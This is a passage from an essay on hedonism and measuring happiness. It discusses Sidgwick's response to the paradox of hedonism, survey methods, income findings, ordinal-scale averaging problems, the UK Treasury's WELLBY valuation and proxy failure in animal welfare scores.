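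Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, offer the best explanation so far of these mixed results. They argue that the Denver questionnaire combines two attitudes. Aspiring to happiness means treating it as an important goal, while concern about happiness means judging how happy one is and worrying about the answer. In student and community samples totalling 1,815 people, concern was associated with lower wellbeing, both at the time and later, but aspiration was not. Daily diaries suggested that this was partly because people who were concerned about happiness more often felt bad about their feelings during pleasant events.

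If this is right, Mill was wrong to think that people should not make happiness their aim, but nearly right that people stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are. Two people at a party might notice that they are not enjoying themselves much. If one shrugs and the other wonders what is wrong with her, only the second makes her evening worse. These studies observed people's attitudes without changing them, so they don't show whether teaching people to worry less about happiness would make them happier.

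Other people's expectations may also matter. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* reports that people who feel society expects them to be happy have lower wellbeing, especially in happy countries. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?*, a review of happiness training courses, holds that researchers have discarded most doubts about whether people can pursue happiness successfully. That goes too far, because newer studies support the doubt about self-judgement. But the evidence is far from showing that everyone who tries to be happy will fail.

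### A standard that nobody has to aim at

Sidgwick accepted the paradox of hedonism but remained a hedonist. He argued that the standard we use to judge conduct need not be what people consciously aim at. If people bring about more happiness when they act from love, curiosity or ambition than when they act from general benevolence, utilitarianism recommends those motives.

Sidgwick thought an individual's pursuit of pleasure was "self-limiting" but not self-defeating. A sensible hedonist puts pleasure out of mind for long stretches and returns to it now and then to decide what to do next. Sidgwick did not think this would be hard, because people in every walk of life forget their original purpose and start to treat the means as ends. Even a man who cared only about his own pleasure could come to care about a project by working at it. Sidgwick conceded that some people find an exalted happiness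 in giving themselves up entirely for God or another person, and that nobody can do this while also making sure of his own happiness. But he thought such states too rare to matter much.

Sidgwick said much the same about society as a whole. He argued that people live more happily if they pursue truth, beauty and freedom for their own sakes, so it is indirectly rational to do so. But when one of these pursuits conflicts with the others or causes suffering, he thought people should decide how far to take it by its effect on happiness.

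This answers the claim that the paradox refutes hedonism, but it doesn't make hedonism easy to live by. Sidgwick asks a scholar to pursue truth for its own sake and also to believe, when she reflects, that truth is valuable only because of the happiness it brings. An objective list theorist has a simpler explanation, that scholars enjoy finding the truth because they see that it is worth finding. But Sidgwick's example of games counts against this as a general explanation, because players try hard to win and enjoy it enormously, though few think winning at cards is good in itself.

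The paradox matters much less to a hedonic utilitarian who wants to make other people happy. A health minister can think all day about patients' pain without spoiling anybody's enjoyment. She might do some harm by running a campaign telling everyone to be happy, but her more serious problem is finding out how people feel.

### Asking people how they feel

Researchers mostly use three methods, which record different things.

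| Method | What people do | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Answer a phone prompt at random moments in the day | Feelings at that moment | Interrupts people, and they may ignore prompts at the best and worst times |
| Day reconstruction | Divide yesterday into episodes and rate the feelings in each | Remembered feelings, with how long each episode lasted | Relies on memory, though only of one day |
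| Life satisfaction | Rate their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | A judgement about life | Depends on what comes to mind and what people compare their lives with |

Experience sampling comes closest to the moment-by-moment readings that Kahneman and his co-authors wanted to add up. Day reconstruction, which Kahneman helped develop in 2004, is a cheaper substitute. It lets researchers weight each feeling by how long it lasted, which people often fail to do when they look back on a whole episode. Life satisfaction questions aren't about feelings, so someone can say she is satisfied because she has raised three children and paid off her house, regardless of how she has felt lately.

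The methods can disagree about who is badly off. Andreas Knabe and colleagues studied employed and unemployed people in Germany in 2010. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, and they also felt worse than employed people during similar activities. But they spent more of the day on things that most people like better than work, so over the whole day their feelings were about as good. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an employed woman spends 8 hours at work at +1 and 6 hours at leisure at +4, and an unemployed woman spends all 14 hours at leisure at +2.5:

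employed: (8 × 1) + (6 × 4) = 32

unemployed: 14 × 2.5 = 35

The unemployed woman thinks her life is going badly, though her day was slightly better when measured by happiness minus suffering. Both assessments could be correct. A government that wants to raise life satisfaction should worry a good deal about her, but a hedonic utilitarian would first want to know whether she feels bad about her life at other times.

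Researchers had a similar dispute about income. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but that their feelings on the previous day stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, using phone prompts, found that feelings kept improving well above that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth together concluded in 2023 that the levelling off was real only among the least happy people. The 2010 questions had been too crude to pick up differences between people who were already fairly happy, and this measurement error had persuaded many readers that money above a certain level does nothing for people's feelings.

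### Choosing against one's own happiness

Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. One question described two jobs, one paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that left time for only six. People said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

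The two answers usually agreed, but *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a post by Kimball on the blog Supply Side Liberal, reports that people were more likely to choose the higher-income option than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied. Their expectations about other things, such as their sense of purpose, their control over their lives and their families' happiness, helped to explain the difference.

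The participants chose against their own forecasts of happiness, so these results can't be explained by the fact that people are often wrong about what will make them happy, as those who dream of California are. A desire theorist will say that happiness was only one of the things they wanted. A hedonist can reply that some were thinking of their families, and that others would simply be worse off in the better-paid job. The choices were also hypothetical, although Kimball says that real choices depart from forecasts of happiness in similar ways.

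Kimball and his co-authors therefore doubt that governments should aim at the answers to a single question. They invoke Goodhart's law to argue that if answers about life satisfaction give less weight to income, future generations and people in other countries than people themselves would, a government that targeted those answers would tend to find policies that neglect these things.

Suppose that a million pounds spent on parks raises total life satisfaction by 30 units, and the same sum spent on schools raises it by 20. The schools also improve children's prospects, which people would value at another 25 units. By people's own weights, schools are better by 45 to 30, but a government that looks only at satisfaction will build parks. Prosperous towns may once have had both good parks and good schools, so satisfaction seemed to track both. By Kimball's strict test, a measure is safe as a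 target only if it cannot rise while overall wellbeing falls.

Hedonists and their critics can agree on much of this warning. A hedonic utilitarian also cares about future children and foreigners, and a survey of today's citizens leaves out most of their happiness. She would blame those failures on what the survey covers. The two sides disagree about income. If people want more money than would make them happiest, Supply Side Liberal takes this to mean that a happiness index undervalues money, while a hedonist would say that people overvalue it.

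Kimball and his co-authors suggest combining many questions into one index, weighted by people's stated choices. This would capture more of what people care about, but it makes their preferences the standard, so a hedonist could not accept it as a better measure of her goal. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, defends the use of preferences more directly. He thinks economists should not replace preferences with happiness, because the idea of happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. He also rejects the view, associated with Kahneman, that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures.

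Economists who follow Hausman's advice and rely on preferences would be exchanging one imperfect indicator for another. Most of the volunteers who put their hands in cold water, for example, preferred to repeat the trial that contained more pain. His advice is easier to defend for valuing roads and houses, where people know roughly what they are getting, than for pain or mental illness.

### Whether the answers can be averaged

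Survey answers can rank people by happiness, but they don't measure how far apart people are. Suppose everyone in one town says they are "pretty happy", while in another town half say "very happy" and half say "not too happy". If we score "very happy" as 3, "pretty happy" as 2 and "not too happy" as 1, both towns average 2. If the step up to "very happy" is twice as large as the step below it, the scores become 4, 2 and 1, and the second town is ahead with 2.5. If the lower step is larger, the first town is ahead.

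In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this difficulty affects nearly all research that compares average happiness. Even if more people in one town chose the top answer and fewer chose the bottom one than in another town, its average happiness could be lower, because people who give the same answer may feel very differently. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that the feelings behind the answers follow a bell curve. Bond and Lang showed that unless two groups have equal spreads, a change in the scale can reverse which group has the higher average while keeping every individual in the same order.

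Suppose that group A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group A is happier on average. Now suppose that true happiness is *e*^*x*, where *x* is the old value, so that each step up the scale is worth more than the one before. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

*e*^(μ + σ²/2)

This is *e*^1.5, or about 4.48, for group A and *e*^1.52, or about 4.57, for group B. Group B is now ahead because it has more people at the very top. Bond and Lang found they could reverse well-known results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible.

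Some researchers accept the mathematics but question whether such reversals are plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that reversing many results would require people to use the answer scale very unevenly. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's numerical ratings of their feelings predict later actions such as leaving a job, a home or a partner, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This suggests that the ratings carry real information. It is weaker evidence that each step on the scale reflects an equal change in feeling, since the chance of leaving a job need not rise evenly with misery.

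Other economists have proposed avoiding the problem by comparing medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however the scale stretches. That works for ranking two groups, but it is little use to a hedonic utilitarian, who wants the total. The median would not change if the most miserable tenth of a population became twice as miserable.

Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) measured how long people took to answer. Someone far above the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should answer faster than someone close to it, so response times can show differences within a category. Their online experiment contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but broadly supported the usual conclusions. In 2025, Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur tested a large collection of published results. They found that mild unevenness in the scale rarely changes whether something appears to raise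 or lower wellbeing, but often changes how large its effect appears compared with other effects.

The dispute has therefore narrowed to how large the effects are. It is reasonable to believe that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less safe to say that it is three times as bad as a divorce. The problem lies in how people report their feelings, which may well have definite sizes that the answers don't reveal. Governments need to know those sizes to compare policies.

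### The British wellbeing-adjusted life year

The United Kingdom has gone further than most countries in putting a price on wellbeing. Since 2011 its statistics office has asked large samples of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile their activities are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. In 2021 the Treasury published guidance on using the life satisfaction question to judge public spending. The guidance uses a unit called the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. The guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

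Suppose that a befriending scheme for lonely pensioners raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years. That makes

200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs

or £2.6 million at the central value, with a range from £2 million to £3.2 million. If the scheme costs £1 million, it passes easily. Without such a unit, an official might have recorded only a small saving in visits to the doctor.

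The lower price comes from the value the government already places on a year of good health. If that value is £60,000, a healthy person's satisfaction is 8, and a life at 2 is no better than being dead, then a year of health is worth six points, or £10,000 a point. If the dividing line were at 0, the year would be worth eight points, or £7,500 each, so the price depends on where one puts something like the neutral point. The higher price comes from estimates of how much extra income raises life satisfaction. If the effect is small, it takes a lot of money to match one point.

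The WELLBY also treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one scheme moves 100 people from 8 to 9 for a year, and another moves 60 people from 2 to 3 for a year. The first produces 100 WELLBYs and the second 60. If the step from 2 to 3 is actually twice as large, the second scheme does more good, by 120 to 100. Both schemes would still help, but the Treasury would fund the one that does less good.

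There is no well-known case of a British department gaming the WELLBY as Hanoi's residents gamed the bounty on rats. The measure is young, officials use it alongside other evidence, and no minister's pay depends on it. But a department could still game it by choosing the most favourable study of a scheme it prefers, or by reporting WELLBYs only for projects that do badly in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

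Survey results can also be distorted without anyone intending it. Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos compared answers to the British questions and found that people report higher wellbeing over the telephone than face to face. A statistics office that switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews could therefore make the country appear happier. The error is in how people report their wellbeing, and statisticians can correct for much of it once they know about it.

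A hedonist's more basic complaint is that the WELLBY leaves out feelings. The statistics office asks about yesterday's happiness and anxiety, but the Treasury's price applies to life satisfaction. A drug that spared patients an hour of pain every day might hardly change their life satisfaction, and would then produce almost no WELLBYs. A desire theorist may think the Treasury chose well, because a person's judgement of her own life covers whatever she cares about. No British government has tried to maximise happiness in the hedonist's sense, so the British experience provides little evidence about what happens when a government does.

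### Scores for animals that cannot answer

Hens can't answer surveys about how satisfied they are, so farmers, shops and inspectors rely on scores, which may be based on the space per bird, the number of lame animals or the state of their feathers. In *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024), the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit apply John and colleagues' account of proxy failure to these measures and propose a practical way to reduce it.

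Such a score could stop reflecting how the animals feel. If an inspector counts lame cows, a farmer can treat their feet, which helps the cows, or send the lame ones to slaughter the day before the visit, which improves the score faster. If the inspector counts pecking injuries, a farmer can give the hens more room or trim their beaks. Hedonists and their critics can agree that sending lame cows away or trimming beaks would be a failure, because the animals feel no better than before or feel worse.

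Animals also provide a case where the goal itself is disputed. Some hens are blind from birth, and evidence suggests they peck one another less and show less stress in crowded sheds. The philosopher Paul Thompson has asked whether it would be right to breed such hens for farms on purpose. If they do suffer less, a hedonist who could not improve the sheds would have to count breeding them as progress. Many people find the idea repugnant because the hens would be unable to see, even if a report that they felt better were accurate.
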